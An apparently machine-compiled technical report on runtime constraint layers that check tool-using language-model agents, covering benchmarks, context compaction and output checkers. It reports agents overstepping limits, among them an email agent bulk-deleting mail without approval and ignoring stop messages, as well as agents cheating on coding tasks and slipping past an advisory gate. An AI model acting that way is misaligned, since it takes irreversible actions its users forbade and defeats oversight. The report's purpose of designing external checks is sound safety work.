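# Runtime constraint enforcement for tool-using language-model agents over many turns

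## What a constraint layer is and where it sits in an agent's loop

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose each step and software tools to carry it out. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings, issue refunds and edit code. Whoever deploys an agent usually writes down limits on its behaviour, such as which orders it may refund or what it must ask before it spends a customer's money. A constraint layer is software outside the model that checks, shapes or replaces the model's outputs so that they meet those limits.

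A constraint layer is possible because the model is only one part of the agent. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats an agent as a software system whose behaviour depends on programs, configurations and tool interfaces as well as on the model. The model can only produce text. Another program has to act on that text, for example by issuing a refund, and that program can enforce a limit.

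### The loop, and a refund in five turns

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent, and most agents share its outline. The host program assembles the text the model reads, called the context, from instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model responds with either a message to the user, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. After a tool call, the host runs the function, appends the result to the context and queries the model again.

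Every pass through the loop lengthens the context, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the conversation exceeds a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, a step called context compaction. The trace, which is the full ordered record of messages, tool calls and results, can therefore contain more than the model's current context.

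*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes a written policy for a fictional online shop, and a refund under that policy illustrates the loop. In the first turn, a customer writes that a lamp is the wrong size, asks for a refund and gives an email address, and the model calls a tool to look up the account by email. In the second turn, the tool returns the account number and the model requests the order record. In the third turn, the record shows that the order was delivered and paid for by credit card, and the model tells the customer which item and card the refund applies to and asks for confirmation. In the fourth turn, the customer agrees and the model calls the return tool with the order number, item number and payment method. In the fifth turn, the tool returns the new status, "return requested", and the model tells the customer to expect an email with instructions.

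In this report, a turn is one exchange, in which the agent receives a message or tool result and responds with a reply or action. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from a user's message to the agent's closing reply, and by that count the refund takes two turns. Only the call to the return tool is state-changing, meaning that it alters something outside the conversation.

### Four places to step in

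Before generation, the host decides what goes into the context. For example, it can leave the return tool off the tool list until the account lookup has succeeded. A task profiler also runs at this point. It classifies the task and chooses how strictly and by what method to produce its actions. Withholding a tool and adding it later can prevent the model provider from reusing earlier computation. Providers reuse it only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, and Bolin lists changing the tools mid-conversation among the things that break this match.

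Constrained decoding works during generation, removing tokens (words or pieces of words) that would make the output invalid at each step. It can force the return call into the format the tool accepts and limit the item number to items in this order. It cannot determine whether the customer agreed to the return unless another component has already established that.

Just before a tool call executes, the most information is available for deciding whether to prevent it. The call is fully specified and the trace is available, but the database has not changed. A gate, a deterministic program that allows or refuses a call, can compare the order's status with the policy. A verifier model, a second language model used as a judge, can read the conversation and decide whether "fine, I suppose" meant yes.

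By the time the result arrives, the return has already been created. Software can still record the new status, keep suspicious text in the result out of the agent's context, or stop a false message from reaching the customer. Some rules apply only at this stage. For example, the telecom policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to see a bill's status change to "paid" before telling the customer that the payment went through.

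Checking only state-changing calls before they execute can miss violations in procedures where the agent makes few or no such calls. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gives the example of a telecom agent that helps a customer repair a phone connection. The agent may give ten instructions without making a state-changing call itself, so the check never runs. The paper shows formally that an ideal checker with binding force keeps a procedure valid exactly when it runs at every point where a first departure from the procedure could occur. Checking only state-changing calls therefore covers most of what matters in the refund, where it catches the return call, but very little in the phone repair.

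### Asking and enforcing

The agent prompt in τ²-bench contains the entire policy and the sentence "Try to be helpful and always follow the policy." A prompt like this asks the model to comply, but the model may not. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that about two thirds of one small model's state-changing calls on airline tasks broke rules in its prompt. Enforcing a policy means placing a check between the model's output and the tool, one the model cannot skip, so that a forbidden call does not run even if the model writes it.

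Codex includes a message in the model's context that describes which folders the agent may write to, and it enforces that restriction with a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands. The message helps the model plan within its limits, and the sandbox applies them even if the model plans something else.

Some designs fall between advice and mandatory enforcement. The system that Kang and colleagues evaluated removes the first unauthorised state-changing call after each customer message and sends the agent guidance on the step it missed. The check then switches off until the customer writes again, so an agent could get the call through by repeating it. Kang and colleagues call this mode advisory and do not claim that enforcement is mandatory.

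### The older security ideas

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, describes an earlier form of this problem in computers shared by people with different security clearances. A user who could run programs on such a machine could subvert the operating system meant to contain them. The report's remedy was the reference monitor, a component that sits between every user or running program and every protected object and decides whether to allow each access. It must be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof, and small enough for people to examine in full.

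For an agent, the model takes the place of the untrusted program and the tools take the place of the protected objects. Tamper resistance then includes protecting the facts the monitor relies on. Yu and colleagues' gate accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the model's claim that the customer has approved a transfer has no effect. The requirement that the monitor be small enough to inspect is harder to reconcile with current practice. A few hundred lines of rules can meet it, but nobody can inspect a verifier model line by line, so its verdicts need a different kind of evidence.

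Anderson also argued that security added to a finished operating system would fail because patches could not cover all its unguarded paths. A constraint layer can avoid this problem because an agent's model can reach the outside only through the host program, so a check in the host can be complete even though the model was built first. The problem returns if the host offers a general-purpose command line or a tool that starts other programs.

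*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Its opening example is an airline reservation clerk who may make and cancel bookings for passengers he can name but may not print the passenger list. One principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Another, least privilege, limits each program and user to the smallest set of powers the job needs, so a refund agent would get the return tool and one customer's records, but no tool for changing prices. A third, fail-safe defaults, means that the system refuses access unless there is a reason to permit it. A constraint layer applies this principle by failing closed, which means refusing a call when the evidence for a decision is missing or malformed.

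Adding a tool can easily break complete mediation. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that ships with Codex. Tools that a user connects from outside servers run outside the sandbox and need their own guardrails. If a developer connected a payment tool this way, the sandbox would not check the agent's payments, however thoroughly the developer had tested it.

### Kinds of constraint

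It is useful to sort constraints by the information needed to check them, because that information determines which mechanism can enforce them. The examples below all come from the instructions and policies of τ²-bench.

| Kind | Example | What a check has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the output | A response contains one tool call or one message, never both | The output alone |
| Argument values | A reservation has at most five passengers | The call's arguments |
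| State of the world | A return needs an order with the status "delivered" | The current database record |
| Order of actions | The agent identifies the customer before discussing an order | Earlier calls and their results |
| Consent in conversation | The customer says yes to the listed details before any change | The customer's messages |
| Limits that accumulate | The agent may call an exchange tool only once per order | A count kept over the whole trace |

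A single sentence of policy often mixes several kinds of condition. For example, an airline customer may cancel a flight if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The first three conditions depend on facts about the world. The last depends partly on what the customer said, so *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of a verifier model, classifies the rule by hand as needing both tool data and dialogue.

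Kang and colleagues classed 54.0% of the telecom policy's requirements as ordered workflow steps, compared with 4.7% for airline and 3.6% for retail. A mechanism that does well on airline tasks may therefore have had few rules about order to enforce.

Cumulative limits cause more trouble than their simple arithmetic suggests. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) audited 300 recorded runs from the first version of the benchmark against two added limits, one on the number of distinct orders changed and one of $100 on a running total. The auditors had to decide which amounts belonged in the total. They counted stated payments, certificates, returned-item prices and exchange differences, and found 79 runs over $100. They also had to correct their own labels, because the original labelling program matched calls to results by an identifier that most runs reused, and so paired some completed actions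 with unrelated results. A live counter that used the same identifier would have had the same error.

### τ²-bench

Much of the evidence on constraint layers comes from τ²-bench, which the agent company Sierra released in June 2025 as the successor to its 2024 τ-bench. It has three customer-service domains. In each, the agent gets a written policy, tools that read or change a mock database, and a customer played by another language model. The customer gradually reveals its reason for calling and the few facts it knows. In the telecom domain, the customer also has 30 tools for operating a mock phone that the agent cannot access.

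Barres and colleagues score airline and retail tasks by comparing the final database with the expected one and checking that the agent passed on required information. In telecom, small test functions check the final state, such as whether the phone has service. These checks are easy to run and repeatable, but they can miss constraint violations. An agent that returned the lamp without waiting for the customer to confirm would leave the same database as an agent that waited, so the database check would pass both.

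Kang and colleagues divide the tasks into two kinds. In a refusing task, the customer wants something the policy forbids, and the agent must not make the change. In an acting task, the request is legitimate, and the agent must complete it correctly, including the required steps.

| Domain | Agent's database | Agent tools that change / read data | Refusing tasks | Acting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
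| Airline | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | 6 / 6 | 24 | 26 |
| Retail | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 7 / 6 | 7 | 107 |
| Telecom | 4 customers, 9 lines, 5 plans | 6 / 7 | 43 | 71 |

An agent whose constraint layer blocked every state-changing call could still pass up to 48% of airline tasks, but at most 6% of retail tasks, so higher scores on airline tasks alone may come largely from refusing more often.

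The domains also differ in how much enforcement the tools already provide. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) counts 32 validation checks in the retail tools and 18 in the airline tools. The airline policy states that the software does not check whether a cancellation is allowed. Retail tools also move an order into a status that blocks further changes, which settles some questions the policy leaves open, such as whether a failed attempt uses up the one permitted modification. An outside layer therefore has more to enforce in airline than in retail.

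The benchmark also has errors. Human reviewers of sample conversations found that the simulated customer had made the task impossible in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom cases. Cao judged that seven of the 50 airline tasks depend on ambiguous policy. One clause bars changes to basic economy flights and another lets any passenger change cabin, so it is unclear whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* drops tasks with faulty answer keys or specifications, keeping 26 of the 50 airline tasks from the original τ-bench.

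Sierra released a further version, *𝜏³-Bench*, in March 2026. It adds banking tasks and voice calls and corrects many of the older tasks. By Cao's count, it changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks and left the policy text as it was. Scores from before and after the corrections are not directly comparable. In Sierra's comparison with voice agents, text agents with reasoning scored about 85%, so strong models now succeed on most attempts in the older domains. That figure does not measure how consistently they succeed over repeated attempts.

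### Measuring consistency with pass^k

A customer-service agent meets the same request many times, so an agent that handles it correctly four times in five will regularly mishandle it. The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate trials. The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the chance of at least one success in k trials.

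To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task n times and counts c successes. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it equals zero when b is larger than a. One example is four successes in five trials.

- For k = 1, C(4,1)/C(5,1) = 4/5 = 0.8.
- For k = 2, C(4,2)/C(5,2) = 6/10 = 0.6.
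- For k = 4, C(4,4)/C(5,4) = 1/5 = 0.2.
- For k = 5, C(4,5)/C(5,5) = 0/1 = 0.

For independent trials, the counting formula estimates consistency correctly on average. Raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates it on average when k is above 1. With a success rate of 0.8, that calculation gives 0.64 for k = 2 and 0.33 for k = 5. The counting formula needs at least k trials per task, and with exactly k trials each task scores either 1 or 0. A benchmark score is the mean over tasks.

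The drop from pass^1 to pass^k also indicates whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Kang and colleagues ran a GPT-5.4 agent with no safeguard four times on each of 50 airline tasks. They measured a pass^1 of 0.64 and a pass^4 of 0.46, so the agent passed 23 tasks every time. If every task had carried the same 64% chance of success, pass^4 would have been about 0.17. All the failures were in the other 27 tasks, where the agent succeeded in 36 of 108 runs.

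## Deciding whether a written instruction is enough

Writing a rule into the prompt takes a minute and can be done with any model, so a builder should find out whether that is enough before adding software. A written rule can drop out of the text the model reads, and restating it can fix this. If the model breaks a rule that is still in the text, it needs a check outside the model.

### The deleted inbox

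In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked an agent to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to" (Yue's post, reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that acts through its user's own computer and accounts. It began running commands to delete email in bulk. Yue sent four messages in about four minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but could not stop it by phone and ran to the computer.

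Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the workflow had run for weeks on a test inbox without trouble. Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the instruction was lost in the process. That would not explain why the agent carried on after new messages told it to stop. Another user suggested that the cause was standing instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted all of those she could find beforehand but might have missed something. Accounts of the damage also differ. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says it tried to delete emails.

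In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the case and showed that compaction can produce this kind of failure. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, tools to list, read and delete emails. They asked it for suggestions and told it not to act until they approved. The host compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message such as "continue" then prompted the agent without authorising any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted email in two of those, compared with 28 of the other 75.

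### When compaction removes the rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the same loss in seven models from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Each episode has a rule stated early, then harmless work, then a request for something the rule forbids. Five of the nine tasks use company rules, such as no email to outside addresses and no purchase above $100. The other four use general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, so the grading does not depend on another model's opinion. Chen ran every task three times per model in each condition, for a total of 189 episodes per condition.

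| Condition | Violation rate, all models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No rule stated | 47% | 33–63% |
| Rule in full view, no compaction | 0% | 0% |
| Rule stated, then one compaction | 30% | 0–59% |
| Compaction, with the rule re-inserted afterwards | 0% | 0% |

Without a rule, the models took the forbidden action about half the time (top row), so that is the most a rule could prevent in these tasks. One compaction undid well over half of the rule's effect.

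After compaction, violations of company rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for safety norms. Models learn in training to refuse to hand over a secret key, whether or not the prompt forbids it, but training doesn't teach them which channel a particular company uses for its status reports. Compaction therefore poses the greatest risk to a builder's own rules.

Compliance depended largely on whether the summary kept the rule. Chen had three other models judge 81 compacted conversations and took the majority verdict. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 conversations that still contained it and in 40% of the 63 that did not. GLM-5.1 had no violations after compaction in the main test, largely because of its summaries. On the five company rules, three different agents working from GLM's summaries violated the rule in 7% to 13% of runs, while GLM violated it in 53% when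 working from a summary written by DeepSeek's model. A builder who uses another model for summarising should therefore test that model as well as the agent.

The method of compaction matters too. Chen compared four:

- Dropping the oldest turns led to violations in 38% of runs.
- Summarising in layers led to 36%.
- A single summary written by a model led to 26%.
- Keeping the oldest and newest turns and dropping the middle led to none.

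The last result occurred because the rule was in the oldest turn. Keeping that turn would not preserve an instruction that a user gives halfway through the conversation.

The rule's location in the prompt made an equally sharp difference. Violations did not rise when Chen put the rule in the system message, which holds the developer's opening instructions and which many host programs do not compact. They rose by 50 points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and 33 when it came from a tool result. Moving a fixed rule into a protected system message takes almost no effort and should be the first remedy. It cannot help with limits that users set as they go, as Yue did.

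Chen's conditions were harsh because the summaries had a tight word limit and the agent had to finish with a single tool call, which probably pushed it towards acting. When the limit was lowered from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% of runs to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. The effect also appeared in widely used software. With the standard summarising component of LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek's model broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

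Ordinary coding work shows a milder loss. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, extracted 269 user constraints from 44 real sessions between people and coding agents, and found that 81% remained after the next summary. Summaries dropped 6.2% of requirements about what to build and 36.8% of limits on what the agent should leave alone. An agent can recover much of what it is building by rereading its own files, but an instruction not to touch something usually exists only in the conversation, so the agent can't recover it once a summary omits it.

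### When the rule is still in view

A rule's effect can also weaken in a conversation that hasn't been compacted. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tests 12 models as agents debugging a simulated web application. In the second turn, the agent reads a policy file with eight formatting rules: three requirements, such as including the incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 turns, the agent receives a request for a detailed report on the incident, and simple text matching checks the report against all eight rules.

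Gamage ran several versions of this experiment. One added 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools to the context, about 10,000 tokens, to test whether the extra text reduces compliance with the rules. The control used the same script without the added descriptions, so any decline in the control comes from the conversation itself. The table shows compliance in the control for Mistral Large 3, with 30 trials at each depth.

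| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |

At turn 16, every report included the incident number, but two thirds broke the ban on bullet points. One likely reason is that the incident number appears in every earlier response, so the model has examples to copy. Following a prohibition produces no such examples, and once the model breaks the ban, the bullet points stay in the conversation and can lead to more. Compliance with a required field is therefore poor evidence of compliance with a prohibition, and a monitor has to test each prohibition directly.

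The split between requirements and prohibitions is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The models obeyed the ban on "however" throughout. Qwen 3.5, an Alibaba model, included the incident number in 100% of trials but ended its report with a required closing phrase in under half of trials at every depth. Gemma 4 31B, from Google, followed every rule in every control trial. All eight rules concern formatting, and a request for a detailed report makes bullet points more likely, so the rates may not carry over to a rule such as never revealing a password. Gamage names testing such a rule as the next experiment. The safer conclusion for builders is that a rule that passes at turn 5 needs another test at the length of a real run.

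### Several limits at once

Real deployments rarely have just one rule. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tool-use cases, each combining about seven of 12 categories of constraint. The constraints include a cap on the number of tool calls, a required order of calls, and requirements for valid arguments and for the length and content of the final answer. A program checks every step and, when the model breaks a constraint, returns an explanation and asks for a correction.

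Under the strict measure, a model must solve the task without breaking any constraint at any point. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the nine models Ye and colleagues tested, at 18.2%. This score also counts failures to solve the task, so it understates how often models followed the constraints, but every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the cases. Caps on tool calls were among the most frequently broken constraints, although a counter in the host program can enforce them exactly.

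The checker's explanations helped some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of cases without a violation and 34.2% when corrected violations were allowed. GPT-5.2 rose only from 18.2% to 24.5%. A model that follows instructions poorly may still do well with a checker that explains its decisions, if the model is good at using the explanations.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those tested in CCTU. The closest recent measurement is *ComplexIF* (2026), a November benchmark that tests whether models follow several constraints over several turns. All 14 models failed the same 421 of its 1,168 tasks, and on average, about three quarters of the models failed a given task. Recent models therefore still struggle with combined constraints. Because the tasks differ from those in CCTU, we cannot use these results to infer how much tool-use scores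 have risen.

### The case for relying on the prompt

A builder might reasonably answer that models keep improving and that repeating a rule costs almost nothing. Both points have evidence behind them.

Models differ widely in how well they follow written rules, and the newer or larger model usually does better. In Gamage's control version, GPT-4o broke at least one of the eight rules in 87% to 100% of trials, depending on depth, while its successor, GPT-4.1, did so in 3% to 33%. On format constraints in *ComplexIF*, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 73.2%, while two smaller models passed about 32%. Models also differ in how many rules they lose during compaction. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, and counted how many rules each summary left out. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three, those by GPT-5.4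 left out 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. A builder with a strong model and short conversations may see very few violations.

Re-inserting the rule also works well. In Chen's version, called Constraint Pinning, the host stores the rule outside the compacted text and puts it back word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models and all four compaction methods. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the conversation. Adding the rule at the end of the context also lets the model provider keep reusing earlier computation.

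Chen's method needs someone to identify the rules first. Wang and colleagues automated that step with a small model that reads each user message, copies any lasting constraint to a list and attaches the list to the summary. The list held more than 90% of constraints, while the summaries alone kept 1% to 12%, depending on the type of conversation. When asked to choose between an action that respected the constraint and one that broke it, a model chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

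An agent can still break a rule after it is restated. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the recreated inbox, the agent deleted email without approval in 13 sessions out of 100, down from 30. This result is worse than Chen's, possibly because of the summary, which in at least one session had recast the task as deleting promotional email and so contradicted the restated rule. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before compliance falls to 50%, about every ten turns for Mistral Large 3, but reports no experiment on doing so. That threshold is also lenient, and Mistral's compliance was only 73% three turns after it read the rule. The effect of restating a rule on every turn of a long, uncompacted conversation remains unmeasured, since neither Chen nor Wang and colleagues tried it.

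Models also break rules that are still in their context. In Salle and colleagues' programming tasks, cheating began before the first compaction, so losing the rules to compaction cannot have started it. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom reached compaction, yet it cheated in most of its runs on those tasks. Unguarded agents on τ²-bench also break policies that stay in their prompts throughout.

### An argument from robot control

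*SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a rule in the prompt with a check outside it, using a stronger model than most of these studies did. Language models controlled a simulated robot arm by writing and running code. Each task was to move an object without touching an obstacle, which counted as hit if it shifted by more than a millimetre. With the rule only in the prompt, GPT-6-Astra avoided the obstacle in 34.4% of 320 runs. It was no safer here than the older GPT-5.5, which managed 43.8%.

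Xu and colleagues argue that text added during a task can weaken a constraint written in the prompt. By the time a robot arm nears an obstacle it must avoid, the context holds tens of thousands of tokens and the rule is near the beginning. Their system therefore records the obstacle's position outside the conversation. Before each movement, a program rejects any planned route that passes within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it. This check works the same way however long the task runs. With this system, GPT-6-Astra avoided the obstacle in 91.9% of runs and completed 81.2% of tasks, compared with 50.0% without it.

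Some of that gain is unrelated to memory, because the system also helps the model plan detours and choose which side to grasp the object from. The unaided agent often mentioned the obstacle in its reasoning and then planned a path straight through it, so forgetting cannot be the whole cause. Stored routines from earlier tasks made its performance worse, because the agent had learned them in scenes without obstacles and replayed them unchanged. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for outside checks than for any one explanation of why prompts fail. The rise in completed tasks may not carry over to agents whose checks only refuse bad actions and don't suggest better ones.

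### A test for each rule

A builder can sort rules by asking three things about each one.

Whether a written instruction is enough depends partly on how hard a violation is to undo. An overlong reply does little harm. A payment, a deleted record or a message to an outsider may be impossible to take back, and then even a low violation rate is too high. A small harm that recurs thousands of times can also justify a runtime check.

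A written rule is most likely to hold if it is in a protected system message and the conversation lasts only a few turns, too short to be compacted. It is least likely to hold if a user mentions it in passing during a run that the host will compact several times. For cases in between, the builder should re-insert the rule after each compaction and test it at the longest length expected in use.

Whether a written instruction is enough depends on whether a program can tell if an action breaks the rule. If the rule depends on a number, a status or an earlier call, a program can check it every time, and there is little reason to rely on a prompt alone. If it depends on tone or on what a customer meant, the system has to rely more on the prompt, and a second model or a person should review actions where a mistake would be serious.

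| Rule | Undoing a violation | Can a program decide? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be patient with upset customers | Usually an apology | No | Prompt |
| Keep replies under 100 words | Easy | Yes | Prompt, with a length check if it matters |
| Refund only delivered orders | Difficult once paid | Yes, from the order record | Check before the call |
| Delete no email until the user approves | Difficult or impossible | Yes, if the host records approval | No power to delete before approval |
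| Cancel only for a reason that the insurance covers | Difficult | In part | Program for the facts, second model or person for the reason |

The host can check the inbox rule without interpreting the conversation if it provides an approval button and records the click. In Yue's case, hiding a delete tool would not have been enough, because the agent worked through a general command line. The agent's access to the mail account needed to be read-only, which would have been sufficient for the whole job because it was asked only for suggestions.

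The number of test runs limits how much a clean record can prove about a rule that stays in the prompt. If a tester sees no violations in n independent runs, the true violation rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. So Chen's 189 clean episodes with the rule in view are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 1.6% on those tasks. A builder would need about 300 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1%. Even then, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a month could break the rule nearly 100 times a month.

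## Profiling the task and choosing how actions are produced

Once a builder knows which rules need a check, the task profiler chooses how the agent produces its actions. Either the model proposes an action and a program checks it, or a program lists the valid actions and picks one. The second method, called deterministic generation, works only if a program can list the valid actions.

The clearest published example is by Gürsun (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance*, from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence.

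### Gürsun's loop

The framework treats a task as a repeated cycle of observation, action and reward. The builder describes the task through a fixed interface that includes the possible observations and actions, the reward, and a validity check that returns true or false for any proposed action.

1. After a warm-up period, the profiler, which is a prompt to a language model, reads the description and returns a set of labels. One of them names the method for producing actions.
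2. Between rounds of play, the reasoning module reads records of past runs and asks the model to write rules of the form "if this observation, then this action". It stores each rule with its success rate.
3. On each turn, the model proposes an action with the applicable rules in its prompt.
4. The generation module runs the validity check. If the action fails, a program lists all valid candidates and submits the first, or a random one where the task permits.

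Gürsun tried this on two games. In Guess My Number, the agent has 15 turns to find a secret number between 0 and 10,000. Each guess returns the distance to the target, with an error that shrinks fivefold every turn and is negligible after the fifth. In Wordle, the agent has six turns to find a five-letter word, and each guess shows which letters are in the right place, which belong elsewhere in the word, and which are absent. The profiler labelled the games like this:

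| Feature | Guess My Number | Wordle |
|---|---|---|
| Structure over time | Sequential | Cumulative |
| Where rules apply | A specific turn | The whole run |
| How to extract rules | From single steps | From whole runs |
| Useful past examples | Successes | Successes and failures |
| Method for producing actions | Hybrid guided | Deterministic enumeration |

The labels are sensible. In the first game, any number in the range is an acceptable guess, so strict checking would help little, and the agent mainly has to learn how to use the hints. In Wordle, every guess adds constraints that apply until the game ends.

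### One turn of Wordle

Suppose the possible words are CRANE, CRATE, TRACE, GRACE, BRACE and BRAVE. The agent guesses TRACE, and the game marks T as absent and the other four letters as correct. The target therefore ends in RACE and does not start with T. CRANE, CRATE and BRAVE have the wrong fourth letter, which leaves GRACE and BRACE.

The model now proposes CRATE. The validity check rejects it because it contains a T and has no C in fourth place. The program lists the two remaining words and submits the first, GRACE. If that is wrong, only BRACE is left.

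Models make this kind of mistake even when they have understood the feedback. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026), a study of training small models to play dialogue games, reports a Wordle game with the target GRIND. After two guesses, the model correctly wrote that R and N were in the right positions. It then guessed "ringer", which has six letters and puts R and N in the wrong places, and the game ended. Gürsun's unguided agents also often restated the constraints correctly and then broke them. Reminding a model of a constraint is unlikely to help much when it has just written that constraint itself.

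### What the experiment measured

Gürsun ran every agent on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, for 30 rounds of 20 games. One baseline used the same basic prompt without the framework, and the other also had a few successful past games in its prompt. Neither improved consistently in either game.

In Guess My Number, the guided agent improved and then levelled off at a higher reward. Its early rules were too specific to particular numbers, and its scores dipped in rounds 8, 11 and 13 while it tested new ones. The rules settled after round 15. In Wordle, Gürsun turned on the generation module only after round 10, to separate its effect from that of the stored rules, and attributes most of the improvement to the module.

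The results on compliance are harder to interpret. Gürsun writes that the guided agent "eliminates constraint violations" in Wordle, but also that the fallback immediately corrected, on average, just over 60% of invalid outputs. In the published algorithm, the fallback's choice goes straight to the game, so a working fallback should correct every invalid guess in the same turn. Either some invalid guesses reached the game, or the average includes rounds in which the fallback was off. The second explanation fits the numbers. If the model made invalid guesses at a steady rate, and the fallback corrected none in the first 10 rounds and all in the next 20, the average would be 67%. Gürsun does not state in the text which rounds the average covers, and describes compliance only as "consistently high", without giving the share of submitted guesses that broke a constraint while the fallback was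 running. Without that share, which a builder would need, "eliminates" is best read as a description of the design.

The experiment also did not test the profiler. The profiler returned the same labels every round, but Gürsun did not run the games with different labels or with a strategy chosen by hand. A developer who knows Wordle would choose enumeration without a profiler.

### How much of the solving the program did

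Two games and one small model are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. A more basic problem is that a program that lists the valid words in Wordle can play the game without a language model. With the six words above, always guessing the first remaining word finds any target within four guesses. Higher rewards after round 10 therefore don't show that the model became more reliable.

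*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate following the rules from playing well. In the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote programs for text games and improved them using feedback from the games. In one mode, the program checks whether the model's move is legal and requests another if the move fails this check. In another, the program chooses every move and no model runs during play. The table gives average reward over 16 single-player games and results for one of them, the number puzzle 2048.

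| Player | Average reward, 16 games | Reward in 2048 | Legal moves in 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0.673 | 0.215 | 96.57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a checking program | 0.745 | 0.308 | 99.86% |
| Program alone | 0.870 | 0.912 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning | 0.844 | 0.745 | 99.94% |

In the game 2048, the program alone made hardly any more legal moves than the model with a checker, but it earned three times the reward. Nearly all of that gain came from better play, so anyone who judged a constraint layer by task reward would wrongly credit the gain to the rules.

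Lou and colleagues also report that their programs reached 100% legal moves in test runs of all 145 games. But when the model played with the checker, some illegal moves got through in seven of the 16 games, and only 96.6% of moves were legal in a sliding-tile puzzle. One possible reason is that the model proposes moves that were absent from the program's training. A checker must correctly classify anything the model writes, whereas a program that generates its own moves only has to get those moves right.

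Gürsun's method also requires a validity check from the start. Wordle can provide one because its rules are short and exact, but someone has to write one for a shop's refund policy.

A valid but wrong guess in Wordle uses up one turn, but in a shop the fallback could do harm even with a perfect check. Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp, and the agent enters the number of an order that has not arrived. A program could list every return the policy permits for this customer, but if it substitutes the first one, it might start the return of a pair of shoes the customer wants to keep. When a call would change state, the program should refuse it and give the valid options to the agent or the customer. Automatic substitution is suitable only where any valid option will do, such as choosing which free appointment to suggest first.

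### Why temperature 0 is different

Developers often set a model's temperature to 0 to make it deterministic. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that hosted models still give varying answers at this setting. The lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different responses, according to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens.

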